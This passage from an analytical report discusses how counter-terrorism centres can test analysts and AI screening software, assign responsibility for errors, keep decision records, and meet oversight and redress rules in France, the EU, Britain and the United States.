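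Low prior odds may explain why these signs worried commanders so little. Suppose they put the chance of a mass assault on any given night at 1 in 10,000, and the signs multiplied the odds by 100. The probability would rise only to about 1%. If the captured plan and the exercises had persuaded them to start at 1 in 500, the same signs would have raised it to about 17%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a mistaken belief about Hamas could have led commanders to discount signs that the collection system had detected.

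Even a 1% chance of an attack might have justified waking the border units and sending more aircraft to watch the fence, since commanders could have reversed both measures by morning. This is easier to see in hindsight, and if similar signs appeared every few weeks, repeated night alerts would tire the troops and teach them to expect false alarms. With a set of small precautions prepared in advance, commanders would not have had to choose between full mobilisation and waiting for more intelligence.

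The sensor failure was a separate problem. Israel had completed a barrier with cameras, radar and underground sensors in 2021, and its defence relied heavily on that barrier and on early warning. The attackers used drones to disable cameras and remote-controlled guns, then broke through the fence in many places. A destroyed camera can leave the control room with no alerts, just as a quiet night does. Control-room software should therefore raise an alert when several neighbouring sensors stop reporting at once, and staff need a way to send out patrols that does not depend on those sensors.

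## Testing whether analysts and software work well together

Israel discovered the weaknesses of its border defence during an attack. A centre can find many of its weaknesses beforehand by giving its analysts and software cases with known answers and tracking how they handle them. Most of the public evidence on such tests comes from airport baggage screening and laboratory experiments. The main evidence from counter-terrorism is David Anderson's 2019 review of the British reforms, which explains why the obvious measure, the number of attacks, does not work.

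### Why attack counts are a poor measure

The official standard for the British reforms was whether the 104 recommendations would make the country safer. Anderson pointed out that completed attacks are so rare in Britain and across the West that nobody can confidently measure how new methods affect their frequency.

Suppose a country suffers an average of two attacks a year and a reform halves that rate. There is still a 26% chance of two or more attacks in the following year. If the reform had achieved nothing, there would be a 41% chance of one attack or none. Even ten years of data would not show whether the reform had worked. Typically there would be 10 attacks in the five years before the reform and 5 in the five years after it, but chance alone would produce a split at least that favourable about 15% of the time. The plotters, the software and most of the staff would also have changed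 by then.

Foiled plots are more numerous, but a rise in their number could mean better detection or more plotting. The number of completed reforms is no better a measure. By January 2019, 85% of the recommendations were complete or on track, but Anderson noted that many of them could not guarantee greater safety. MI5 and the police also gave him statements describing the benefits they had seen or expected. He found these useful summaries of progress, but they were not an authoritative assessment and did not consider what staff could have achieved with the same effort elsewhere.

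### What a centre can measure

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Hits on seeded cases | The share of planted threats that end in the right decision | It rises if analysts simply flag more of everything |
| Time to decision | The time from the arrival of information to a decision about what to do | An average can hide a few very long waits |
| Errors caught and introduced | The software's mistakes that analysts correct, and the right outputs that they overrule | It requires cases with known answers |
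| Differences between groups | Hit rates and false-positive rates for each group of people | Small numbers can hide a real difference or suggest a false one |

These measures should cover the whole team. Suppose the software flags 90% of threats, analysts recognise 80% of those, and officers act in time on 90% of the threats analysts recognise. The centre then responds in time to only 65% of all threats, even though each stage succeeds at least 80% of the time.

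A hit rate needs a false-positive rate beside it. Suppose that a team finds 70% of planted threats and wrongly flags 5% of harmless cases, and that after a training course the figures are 80% and 10%. The team may have become better at recognising threats, or just readier to report them. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty, separates the two. Its standard measure of the ability to tell threats from harmless cases is

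*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-positive rate),

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve. The team's *d′* was 2.17 before the course and 2.12 after it, so by this measure its ability hardly changed.

The formula assumes that the evidence varies as much among threats as among harmless cases, which may be wrong. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) reports a study in which 71 professional screeners took the same kind of test twice, once with threats in one image in eight and once with threats in half the images. Hits and false alarms both rose when threats were common. But *d′* was higher when threats were rare, which would mean that screeners became better and faster as threats became rarer. Buser thought this implausible and preferred a related measure that allows for unequal variation. With the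 variation Buser estimated for X-ray images, the invented team's score on this measure rises slightly, from 1.89 to 1.99. A small change on either measure is therefore weak evidence that the course worked.

The slowest cases matter most when measuring time to decision. If analysts settle 99 alerts within an hour but the hundredth waits 89 days, as the alert about the Manchester bomber would have, the median is still under an hour. A centre should therefore report the longest waits separately.

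Matched files make it easier to detect differences in how groups are treated. The centre could prepare 200 harmless cases in two versions that differ only in the person's name, and give the two versions of each case to different analysts. If the analysts flag 12 people under one set of names and 24 under the other, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in 20. This test can detect unequal treatment by analysts, or by software that reads names, but not a rule that selects one community through its travel routes, because both versions contain the same route.

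### Replaying past cases

The centre starts with the cheapest test, which is to run new software on old records and check whether it flags the people who turned out to be dangerous. This can expose gross failures and show roughly how much work analysts would have at each alert threshold.

The main weakness of replaying past records is that they rarely include threats that everyone missed. Suppose 30 threats passed through a centre in some period, and the old software found 20 of them. The records list only those 20, because the other 10 remain unknown. New software finds 16 of the 20 and 8 of the other 10, which is 80% of all the threats, compared with 67% for the old software. But the replay counts only the 20 recorded threats, so the new software scores lower than the old, 80% against 100%, and the 8 extra threats it found count as false alarms.

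Old files may also contain later knowledge. After 2017, MI5 updated its records on closed subjects by hand, using bulk personal datasets. A replay of a 2016 decision must use the file as it stood in 2016, or the software will benefit from facts that no analyst had at the time. A language model may also have learned about a famous attack from news reports in its training data. Changing the names helps, but the model could still recognise the events, so recent unpublished cases make better tests.

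### Running the software without acting on it

Next, the software can process live information, which is usually less tidy than the data in a replay, while its alerts go only to a small evaluation team. This shows how many alerts it raises on an ordinary day, whether it can read every incoming format, and how often it disagrees with analysts who cannot see its output.

The trial cannot measure over-reliance, because no analyst sees the software's answer. It also leaves most alerts without a known outcome. If the evaluators investigate only the alerts that look serious to them, they will learn little about their own mistakes. A month may also pass without a genuine threat, and the trial would then measure only false alerts.

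The centre also needs to decide beforehand how evaluators will pass on an alert about an apparently imminent attack, since they could hardly ignore it to protect the experiment. They should record each alert they pass on so that they can exclude those cases from the comparison. Even if nobody acts on the alerts, the trial intrudes on people's privacy because the software still searches their records.

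### Artificial threats in airport scanners

The third test is to plant known cases in analysts' ordinary work. Airports do this by adding recorded images of weapons to X-rays of real bags, a method called threat image projection. When a screener suspects something and presses a button, the system immediately reveals whether it had added a threat. If it had, the screener inspects the bag again without the added image; otherwise, staff search the bag.

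In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed almost 1.2 million such events from 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared screeners' scores on the artificial images with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who found more artificial threats also found more real items. Each standard deviation increase in a screener's score on the artificial images was associated with nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test.

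The artificial images still made screeners look better than they were. In the covert tests, screeners found 79% of the items, a lower share than with the artificial images. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, investigated whether screeners were recognising the fakes. In about one image in six, the added item lay at an odd angle to everything around it, which made it slightly easier to find. Without this flaw, the airport's miss rate would have risen only from 11.7% to 12.8%. Bags with simple contents raised the detection rate much more. The rate was about 10 percentage points lower when the researchers excluded these bags, and a terrorist would presumably avoid a nearly empty bag.

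One screener's score also depends on luck, because some images are much harder than others. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation between scores that comes from real differences between people. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, enough for comparing groups. They recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for someone's job, which took 214 images on average. If *r* is the reliability of one test, a test *k* times as long has a reliability of

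*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Doubling the length of a test with a reliability of 0.7 raises its reliability to 0.82. As the average score at the airport rose, the test distinguished less well between screeners, and by the last six months it needed 189 images to reach a reliability of even 0.7. The data could not show whether the screeners had improved or had become familiar with the images.

### Whether planted threats improve detection

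Airports also plant threats to counter people's tendency to miss rare ones. *When experience does not promote expertise* (Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson, 2021) found the same tendency among security professionals checking identity cards that were rarely fake.

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reviews experiments on this effect by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues. In one baggage task, reducing the share of images with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. Wolfe's team then inserted short bursts into a long run of images with few targets. During these bursts, half the images had a target and people received feedback. The extra misses disappeared, but false alarms increased. Such bursts also improved people's ability to tell targets from harmless images in two later studies, one of baggage screeners and one of specialists who look for cervical cancer.

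Chen and Howe's own results were less encouraging. They compared having two people read every image with having one person read it mixed with many images containing planted targets, keeping the total amount of work the same. The planted targets raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. Hits and false alarms both increased, with no convincing gain in ability to detect targets. In the first experiment, people also searched for about 23 seconds before deciding there was no target, compared with about 14 seconds under double reading. The participants were looking for letters and blurred discs, so the results may not apply to experts.

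Planted cases therefore seem to make people search longer and report more readily, but only sometimes make them better at telling threats from harmless cases. This can still be worthwhile for a centre where misses matter more than false alarms, if it has staff for the extra work. But the planted cases have to resemble the real threat. In one of Wolfe's experiments, a water bottle that appeared in 44% of images did not help people find a gun that appeared in 1%. Planted files about terrorist fundraising may also fail to help analysts notice someone who is buying explosive ingredients.

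### Planting cases in a centre

At the airport, 2.9% of bags contained an artificial threat. At the same rate, the invented centre with 600 alerts a day would have about 17 planted cases a day, which would take 3.5 hours in total to examine. Each of the fourteen analysts would see 100 planted cases in about 80 working days, but someone would have to write roughly 1,400 convincing files in that time. A centre that can write only 20 a month should use them to judge the team, not individual analysts.

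Analysts may recognise a planted file because the phone number has no history or the person has no school records. Afterwards, the centre can ask analysts which cases they thought were tests. It should also plant harmless files, so that spotting a fake does not reveal whether it depicts a threat. A file that passes through the software first tests the software and analysts together, while one placed directly in the analysts' queue tests only the analysts.

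Someone outside the team must keep the list of planted cases and remove each one before it reaches the police, a foreign agency or a watchlist. Analysts should get feedback only after they have finished with a case. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who learns that a suspicious bag contains no artificial threat may wrongly assume that it contains no threat at all.

### Full exercises

Covert tests at airports come closest to a full exercise. They can cover bag searches and pat-downs as well as the X-ray image, which is one reason Buser and colleagues do not consider artificial images a replacement for covert tests. In a centre, an exercise might start with a supplier's false report of a chemical order and end when an officer chooses a response. It can expose failures between people, such as a request sent to the wrong mailbox, that no test of an individual analyst would find.

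Staff who know the date of an exercise will be unusually alert. If every exercise involves a plot, they also learn to raise an alarm at anything that resembles a plot, so some exercises should turn out to have a harmless explanation. An unannounced exercise is more realistic but also more dangerous, because armed officers could be sent to respond to a fictitious report they think is real. Organisers must prevent this, and a controller needs to be able to halt the exercise at once.

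A centre should hold some exercises on busy shifts, because exercises on quiet ones could miss a decline in analysts' performance during the shift. In a four-month field study that Buser describes, airport screeners inspected images for up to an hour at a time, and their hit rate declined over the hour only when they had to examine many images per minute.

Centres run too few exercises to establish a failure rate. A centre that passed ten in a row could still have a failure rate as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level.

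### Sampling the alerts that analysts closed

After launch, the centre can look for missed threats among the alerts that analysts dismissed. Suppose analysts dismissed 50,000 alerts in a year, and a separate team re-examines 1,000 of them at random and finds no genuine threat. The analysts could still have missed dozens, because if 50 of the dismissed alerts were genuine, a sample of this size would contain none of them more than a third of the time.

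If a share *p* of the closed alerts is genuine, the chance of finding none in a random sample of *n* is about (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that reduces this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and so

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Here the bound is 3 / 1,000, or 0.3%, so up to 150 of the 50,000 closed alerts could be genuine threats. If there were more than 150, the team would have had at least a 95% chance of drawing one in its sample. The sample gives no reason to think that there are that many.

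The bound assumes that the second team recognises every genuine threat it reads. If the team recognises only 80% of them, the bound rises to 0.375%, or about 188 alerts. Like any second reader, the team should judge each alert before seeing the first analyst's reasons. Even a team that reads perfectly will miss threats that left no evidence in the records.

Re-examining 1,000 alerts at 12 minutes each takes 200 hours. Reducing the bound from 150 to 15 would require a sample of about 10,000 alerts, which would take 2,000 hours. A centre can get more from the same effort by concentrating on the most suspicious alerts. If it draws all 1,000 from the 5,000 closed alerts with the highest scores and finds nothing, at most about 15 threats remain among those 5,000. But it will have learned nothing about the other 45,000, so it should draw part of the sample from them too.

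If the team finds one genuine threat in the original sample, the upper bound rises to about 0.47%, or 237 alerts, and the best single estimate is 50. It is more useful to find out why the analyst closed that alert and search for others closed for the same reason.

Reviews after launch should also count the work that new software displaces. Anderson warned that the new methods for monitoring closed subjects could generate many leads, and that staff assessing them would be unavailable for priority investigations. A rise in reopened cases might look like success even if it delayed more urgent inquiries.

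### When to retest

A new software version needs testing even if the supplier describes the change as minor. The test needs to compare which threats each version finds, as well as how many. Two versions might each find 160 of the same 200 planted threats, while the new one misses 20 that the old one found and finds 20 that the old one missed. If the 20 new misses all involve explosives, the update is probably unacceptable.

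The centre needs new test cases when a new kind of threat appears, because scores on the old cases will stay good even if the team handles the new threat badly. If the team loses two analysts, each of the others has less time per alert, and results from the larger team may no longer hold. Earlier results may also no longer hold after the centre adds a data source, changes a threshold or redesigns a screen. Since some changes go unnoticed, the centre should also repeat a core set of tests at fixed intervals.

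### Which results should stop use

Managers should write the stopping rules before launch, when they have less reason to defend the software. These are examples.

| Result | Immediate step |
|---|---|
| A new version misses serious planted threats that the old one found | Return to the old version |
| Analysts make better decisions without the software's output | Hide the output for that type of case |
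| One group's false-positive rate is far above another's, and chance is an unlikely explanation | Suspend the rule or model responsible |
| The software stops receiving data from a source | Check that source by hand until the data returns |

Rules that stop use when the team finds too few planted threats are unreliable with small samples. Suppose a team normally finds 80% of planted threats and the centre plants 20 a month. A rule that stops use whenever the team finds 13 or fewer would do so by chance about once a year. Lowering the limit to 12 would reduce false stops to about once in 31 months. But if the hit rate fell to 60%, the team would still score above the lower limit in 42% of months. A sensible compromise is to treat 13 or fewer as a warning, run 50 more test cases within a week, and stop use if those confirm the decline.

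Stopping the software has its own risks. If it filters 10,000 files down to 585, the team cannot suddenly read all 10,000 without it. The centre therefore needs a tested fallback, such as the previous version or a simple list of priorities.

### Published government requirements

An April 2025 memorandum from OMB, the White House budget office, sets minimum practices for US federal agencies that use "high-impact" AI, meaning software whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. OMB presumes that police software is high-impact if it identifies suspects, monitors social media or detects weapons. Agencies must test high-impact software before using it, monitor it afterwards, and train and assess the people who operate it. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the software must review its impact assessment.

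The memorandum requires agencies to plan to reassess software after significant modifications, including changes to the software itself and to how or where they use it. Agencies had a year to comply, after which they must safely discontinue any high-impact use that does not meet the requirements. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risk or unacceptably impede critical operations, and limited pilots are exempt if that officer certifies them. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces these practices to a decade of advocacy and an earlier memorandum under President Biden, so the basic approach has survived a change of administration.

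Intelligence agencies do not have to follow the minimum practices, although OMB encourages them to. Two other measures partly fill the gap. A provision of the annual defence act, summarised in ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*, requires the intelligence community's chief AI officer to set testing standards that take account of risk. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, requires testing and evaluation of AI across national security agencies. It ordered standard test methods within 120 days and a governance policy within 90 days that is consistent with OMB's rules where appropriate.

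Under the same document, no company may materially modify a system that missions depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This matters because a centre cannot retest after a change it does not know about. However, officials need to publish the test methods only "where appropriate", so outsiders may be unable to judge them. The privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses the administration of supporting constitutional rights in words only while it accelerates the use of AI.

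None of these documents specifies how many planted threats a team must find or how many closed alerts it must re-examine. Police and intelligence staff in a joint centre may also use the same software under different rules. The centre's managers could apply the stricter rules to everyone, which would at least let them compare the results.

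## Assigning responsibility and reviewing decisions

Stopping rules and retests work only if a named person has to act on them. After a wrongful arrest or a missed attacker, someone also has to find out whether the mistake came from the software, an analyst or a manager. Most of the laws and inquiries on this come from counter-terrorism, while the research on who takes the blame comes from nuclear power, aviation and self-driving cars. Blanchard and Taddeo (2023), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence for Intelligence Analysis*, treat explainability and accountability as one of five sets of ethical challenges, but leave the moral responsibility of analysts who work alongside software to future research.

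### Who answers for what

A centre can divide the duties among six people or bodies, and each needs certain things before anyone can fairly hold them to account.

| Role | Duty | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Judge each alert on the evidence and record why | The original records, enough time, and the right to reject the software's output |
| Supervisor | Reassign overdue alerts and settle disagreements | A live view of the queue and the power to move staff |
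| Head of centre | Set thresholds, staffing and stopping rules | Test results, including the estimated share of threats missed |
| Software owner | Approve new versions, run tests and switch the software off | Access to the logs and control over updates |
| Supplier | Disclose faults and changes, and provide usable logs | Prompt reports of errors from the centre |
| Minister | Fund the centre, authorise the most intrusive measures and answer to parliament | A plain account of error rates and backlogs |

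The software owner should be an official inside the centre, because a supplier has a commercial reason to describe faults as user errors and usually cannot see the secret cases in which the faults occur. The contract also has to set out the supplier's duties, or the supplier may refuse to hand over logs because they contain trade secrets.

The head of the centre accepts in advance that the system will miss some threats, and people can easily forget this. If the threshold lets through one threat in ten, the head should sign a document that states that figure. If someone the system missed then carries out an attack, no analyst is to blame, because none received an alert. If the head tells the minister that 40 alerts a day go unexamined for want of one more analyst, and the minister declines to fund one, a later inquiry should be able to find both the warning and the refusal in writing.

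### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. This protects the technology's reputation.

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off emergency pumps, and more than a third of the reactor's core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, although the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water in the steam generator and no indicator showing that workers had left an important valve in the wrong position two days earlier. Managers had also ignored repeated trouble with clogged filters.

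Thirty years later, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France flight 447 and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it, and all 228 people on board died. Airbus already knew the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them on other aircraft. French investigators listed several causes, while American headlines focused on the pilots. Elish argues that software now shares control of an aircraft but the law still places responsibility on the pilot in command.

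In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software failed to recognise her as a person, and the car's own automatic braking was off while Uber's software was driving. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company. The safety driver, who had been looking down, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

Blame does not always fall on the operator. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not have known that anything was wrong, and investigators had spent months on the case before the public heard of it. Elish infers that operators are most at risk of blame just after a highly publicised accident, a description that fits a terrorist attack very well.

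These are a few selected cases, known mainly through American press reports, so they cannot show how often the pattern occurs. Some operators also deserve criticism. The MI5 officer who delayed a report before the Manchester attack had the intelligence and could have told colleagues the same day, so the inquiry's finding against that officer seems justified.

In practice, a person's responsibility for a decision depends on whether they had the authority, time and information to do better. The full set of checks on an ordinary alert takes about 13 minutes. If ten analysts work eight hours each on 600 alerts, they have 8 minutes for each one, and whoever set the staffing has made the checks impossible to complete. Similarly, if officers approved Lavender's targets after a few seconds, their approval shows almost nothing about the targets. Some officers have said they did this, but the Israeli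 military disputes it.

Luck also affects which analyst misses an alert that leads to an attack. An analyst who examines 40 alerts a day for 220 days sees 8,800 a year. If 1% are genuine and the analyst recognises 80% of those, they will miss about 18 genuine alerts a year while doing a normal job. Most of these will never lead to an attack. If one does, the analyst who received it is probably no worse than their colleagues.

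When an analyst has closed a file on a real threat, a reviewer can run what accident investigators call a substitution test, giving the same file to several colleagues without telling them what happened later. If most of them also close it, disciplining the first analyst will not prevent the next miss. If they all recognise the threat, that is weaker evidence that the first analyst's mistake was unusual. If ordinary analysts recognise such a file 80% of the time, five colleagues will all recognise it in about a third of tests (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), even though one analyst in five would miss it.

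Assigning responsibility clearly can lead people who expect blame to flag everything or hide their mistakes. American aviation has addressed this problem since the 1970s by waiving penalties for many unintentional violations that pilots promptly report. A centre could do much the same, disciplining only people who falsify a record or knowingly skip a check they had time to make.

### What to record about each decision

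A reviewer can apply these tests only if the centre kept a record at the time. The record for the man whose chemical order matched a closed MI5 file might contain these hypothetical entries.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Software version | Phone-matching program 4.2; summary model of 6 May |
| Threshold | 0.70, raised from 0.60 on 3 March by the head of centre |
| Data used | The supplier's report and the closed file, as they stood at 09:14 |
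| Output shown | A score of 0.74 and the exact text of the summary |
| Analyst's judgement | First: 70% sure he is a different man. Final: less than a 5% chance that he has returned to terrorism |
| Reason | His pool-cleaning business is three years old |
| Approver | The supervisor, at 11:40, after reading the originals |
| Outcome | Added later: the phone company reassigned the number two years ago |

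Software can fill in the first four fields and all the times, so the analyst writes only the judgement and the reason. At 600 alerts a day and two megabytes per alert, a year of records takes up about 440 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop.

Keeping the exact output matters most when a language model wrote it, because the same model can produce different text from the same material on another day, and the supplier may withdraw that version. A reviewer who asks the current model to summarise the file again could therefore read a summary the analyst never saw. The record should also include the instructions the model received and the documents it retrieved.

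Staff should be able to add to a record but not change existing entries, and someone outside the centre should hold a copy. A record made after an attack, by people who know how the case ended, is much less useful.

These records can harm people because they preserve suspicion about thousands who did nothing wrong, and a later search could treat an old false alert as a sign of danger. The centre can reduce this risk by excluding the records from operational searches, allowing only reviewers to see them, and setting a fixed date for deletion. Early deletion protects privacy but may destroy evidence that a wronged person needs, so the centre should suspend deletion when someone complains.

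### Separating software, human and management errors

Suppose that the man does turn out to be dangerous and attacks. The records could point to quite different mistakes.

| What the reviewer finds | Likely source of the error |
|---|---|
| Both files held the right phone number, but the software scored the match at 0.41 | Software |
| A clerk had mistyped the number in the closed file | Data entry |
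| The score was 0.66, and the head had raised the threshold to 0.70 to shorten the queue | Management |
| The analyst had time but closed the alert without opening the old file | Analyst |
| The analyst closed the alert after 90 seconds, with 85 others overdue | Probably management |
| The analyst asked for surveillance, and no team was free | Management or funding |

In the first three cases the software raised no alert, so there would be no decision record. Storing a score for every harmless person the software examined would be very intrusive. The centre can instead keep the old version of the software and a history of its thresholds, and rerun that version on the man's data as they stood that day.

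The reviewer then changes one thing at a time. If correcting the phone number produces an alert, the typing error was enough to cause the miss. If restoring the old threshold also produces one, there were two causes, and fixing either would have produced an alert. This is more useful than searching for a single person to blame. It does not show that the alert would have stopped the attack, which also depends on what analysts and officers would have done with it.

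In the hardest cases, reviewers can use the analyst's first judgement to tell whether a wrong summary changed the analyst's mind or failed to correct a mistake they had already made. But an analyst who had seconds to read the summary and no access to the originals would have had little chance of finding the error in it, whether they made their first judgement before or after reading it.

Reviewers should judge a decision before they look at its outcome. An estimate of a 4% chance that a threat is genuine can be sound even if an attack follows, because about one in 25 such cases should turn out to be genuine. Reviewers also need to examine some decisions that ended well, since carelessly closing a case usually does no visible harm.

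### France: two approvals before a name

France's intelligence law of 24 July 2015 created a technique known as the "algorithm", which uses software to examine connection data from telecommunications networks for signs of a terrorist threat, without identifying anyone. The prime minister authorises each algorithm after an opinion from the CNCTR, an independent commission that oversees intelligence techniques. When the software flags something, the agency needs a second authorisation, also after a CNCTR opinion, before it can learn the person's identity.

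The first authorisation lasts two months. To renew it, the agency must report how many identifiers the software flagged and assess how relevant they were. This comes close to making precision a condition of continued use, although the law sets no minimum. A department under the prime minister runs the software, so the agency that wants the names does not handle the raw data. If the prime minister overrides an unfavourable opinion, France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, must rule within 24 hours, and the surveillance cannot start until it has ruled, except in an urgent case.

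Intelligence Online's *Techniques de renseignement* (2026) reports that six algorithms were in service, citing a government report to the chairs of parliament's law and defence committees. The legal framework for these algorithms has changed often. A 2021 bill at the Assemblée nationale made their use permanent and extended it to full web addresses. According to a hearing at the Assemblée nationale, deputies revisited the framework in 2024 and 2025 in laws on foreign interference and drug trafficking. A Constitutional Council decision of 12 June 2025 made another revision necessary, according to a Sénat opinion on a later bill.

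The second approval protects people whom the software flags for a harmless reason, because the state can drop the case without learning who they are. This protection is weaker if the approvers see only a score and the agency's argument, because they can then check the reasoning but not the software. Intelligence Online's *Surveillance des communications internationales* (2026) reports that the foreign intelligence service, the DGSE, has supplied the CNCTR with tools for overseeing the surveillance of international communications. That may be the only practical way to inspect such complicated systems, but an overseer who relies on the agency's tools will struggle to notice what those tools leave out.

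### Human review in EU law

In *Ligue des droits humains*, decided on 21 June 2022, the EU's Court of Justice upheld the directive on airline passenger data but interpreted it narrowly. When software flags a passenger, a person must review the match individually before the passenger information unit passes it to the authorities. National law has to give reviewers clear and objective criteria, and units have to document their processing so that others can check whether it was lawful. Authorities who receive a case should prefer the reviewer's conclusion to the software's.

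The court also ruled out self-learning software that can change the assessment criteria without human intervention. It reasoned in part that nobody might be able to explain why such a program had flagged a passenger, which would make both the review and any later challenge ineffective. A unit can still revise its criteria, but a person has to decide on the change. In the terms used above, the judgment requires both a reviewer and a version history.

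The EU's AI Act requires systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in policing and border control, to have human overseers with the competence, training and authority to disregard the output or stop the system. These overseers must be aware of automation bias. The systems must also log events automatically, and the organisations using them must generally keep the logs for at least six months.

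Where software identifies people from their faces or other biometric data at a distance, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Member states can waive this rule for police, border and asylum work where their law considers it disproportionate, so the exception covers much of what a counter-terrorism centre does. Requiring two confirmations also means missing more true matches. If each person wrongly confirms 20% of lookalikes and wrongly rejects 20% of true matches, and their mistakes are independent, two people confirm only 4% of the lookalikes but miss 36% of the true matches. A centre could send matches they disagree on to a third person instead of rejecting them.

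The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even when a private company runs them. But if police in a joint centre also use the intelligence agency's face recognition software to investigate ordinary crime, that use falls under the Act.

Most of the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as those used in policing. Public authorities have until August 2030 to comply for many systems already in use. The ban on live face recognition by police in public places has applied since February 2025. A member state can allow exceptions, for example to prevent a real and foreseeable terrorist attack, but police then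 need authorisation from a judge or an independent authority. In an urgent case, they can start without it but must request it within 24 hours.

### British judges and parliamentarians

Britain relies more on approving data collection than on approving what software does with the data. Judicial commissioners, who are serving or former senior judges, must approve a minister's warrant for interception or for keeping a bulk personal dataset. They consider whether the minister lawfully concluded that the warrant was necessary and proportionate. Their office also inspects the agencies afterwards.

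A commissioner's approval of a dataset does not cover each search of it, the alert threshold or an analyst's decision to close a file. Inspectors can review these decisions later, but only in samples, and a threshold set too high produces no complaint or warrant to draw their attention. The decision record would therefore be most useful in Britain during inspections, when inspectors could use it to choose cases by version, threshold or type of alert.

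Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee sees secret material and can examine the agencies' policies, spending and some past operations. The prime minister can have sensitive passages removed from the committee's reports before publication. The committee is suited to questions that judges don't decide, such as whether MI5 has enough people to follow up what its software finds.

### American rules and a board without a quorum

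The framework accompanying President Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum treated software that classifies someone as a known or suspected terrorist as a high-impact use of AI. Agencies had to assess the risks of such uses, test performance and train operators to recognise automation bias. The framework also prohibited intelligence reports based solely on AI output unless they warned the reader of this.

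President Trump ordered a review of his predecessor's AI policies in January 2025. His June 2026 memorandum ordered a governance policy, due in early September. The 2024 framework is therefore a useful checklist, but not a reliable guide to current duties.

Outside scrutiny has also weakened. Congress set up the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board to examine counter-terrorism programmes, and its members can see classified material. In January 2025 President Trump removed its three Democratic members, leaving one member on a board that needs three for a quorum. A federal judge ruled in May 2025 that two of the removals were unlawful, but an appeals court suspended the ruling while it considered the case. Without a quorum the board cannot start a new formal review or adopt a report, although its staff can continue some existing work.

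The remaining reviewers are the inspectors general, the courts and the congressional committees, and none of them has quite the same task. Courts mostly hear from people who can show that a programme harmed them, and committee members have many other duties.

### Redress for people wrongly flagged

Most people wrongly flagged by software never find out. Suppose that a centre flags 50,000 harmless travellers, officers stop 2,000 of them, and 5% of those complain. The centre receives 100 complaints, one for every 500 false alerts. A small number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that the software is accurate, and the people who complain are unlikely to be typical of everyone wrongly flagged.

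Travellers to or within the United States can apply to the Department of Homeland Security's redress programme, known as DHS TRIP. Those who share a name with someone on a watchlist can get a redress number to enter when they book a flight, which helps the software tell the two apart. Redress is harder to get for people who are on a list. After a federal court found the procedure unconstitutional in 2014, the government began telling US citizens and permanent residents who apply whether they are on the No Fly List, sometimes with an unclassified summary of the reasons. It generally does not tell other applicants, or confirm whether someone is on the wider watchlist.

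In 2004 an FBI agent misread the instructions on a form and ticked the wrong boxes, which put Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, on the No Fly List. Police arrested her at San Francisco airport in January 2005. The government fought her lawsuit for years, citing state secrets, and the agent learned of his mistake only in 2013, when her lawyers questioned him. In 2014 a judge ordered the government to correct its records. A decision record with a written reason beside the ticked boxes might have exposed the error within days.

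Governments have a serious argument for refusing to confirm who is on a list. A plotter could apply for redress just to learn whether the authorities know about him, and the members of a group could compare their answers. But the government can also use secrecy to avoid a ruling. In 2024 the US Supreme Court unanimously allowed Yonas Fikre, an American citizen, to continue a lawsuit over the No Fly List even though the government had taken him off it. The government had promised not to relist him based on what it then knew, but the court found that this did not rule out doing the same thing again.

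European courts try to give judges access to evidence that is withheld from the complainant. Under the 2022 passenger-data ruling, a court reviewing a decision must be able to examine the evidence, the criteria and how the software works. The person concerned must be able to examine them too, except where state security is at risk. In France, a specially cleared panel of the Conseil d'État reads the secret files. It can order the government to destroy unlawfully held data, but it tells the complainant only whether it found something unlawful. Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal also often hears evidence in private, and a person who loses may never learn whether any surveillance took place.

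Some British courts appoint a special advocate, a security-cleared lawyer who represents the person's interests in closed hearings. After reading the secret evidence, the advocate normally cannot discuss it with the client. This is a severe handicap in disputes about identity, because the client may be the only person who knows, for example, that he gave up a phone number two years ago. In 2009 the House of Lords ruled that people under control orders, which restricted terrorism suspects without a trial, must be told enough about the allegations to give their advocates effective instructions. Courts have not extended this requirement to every kind of case.

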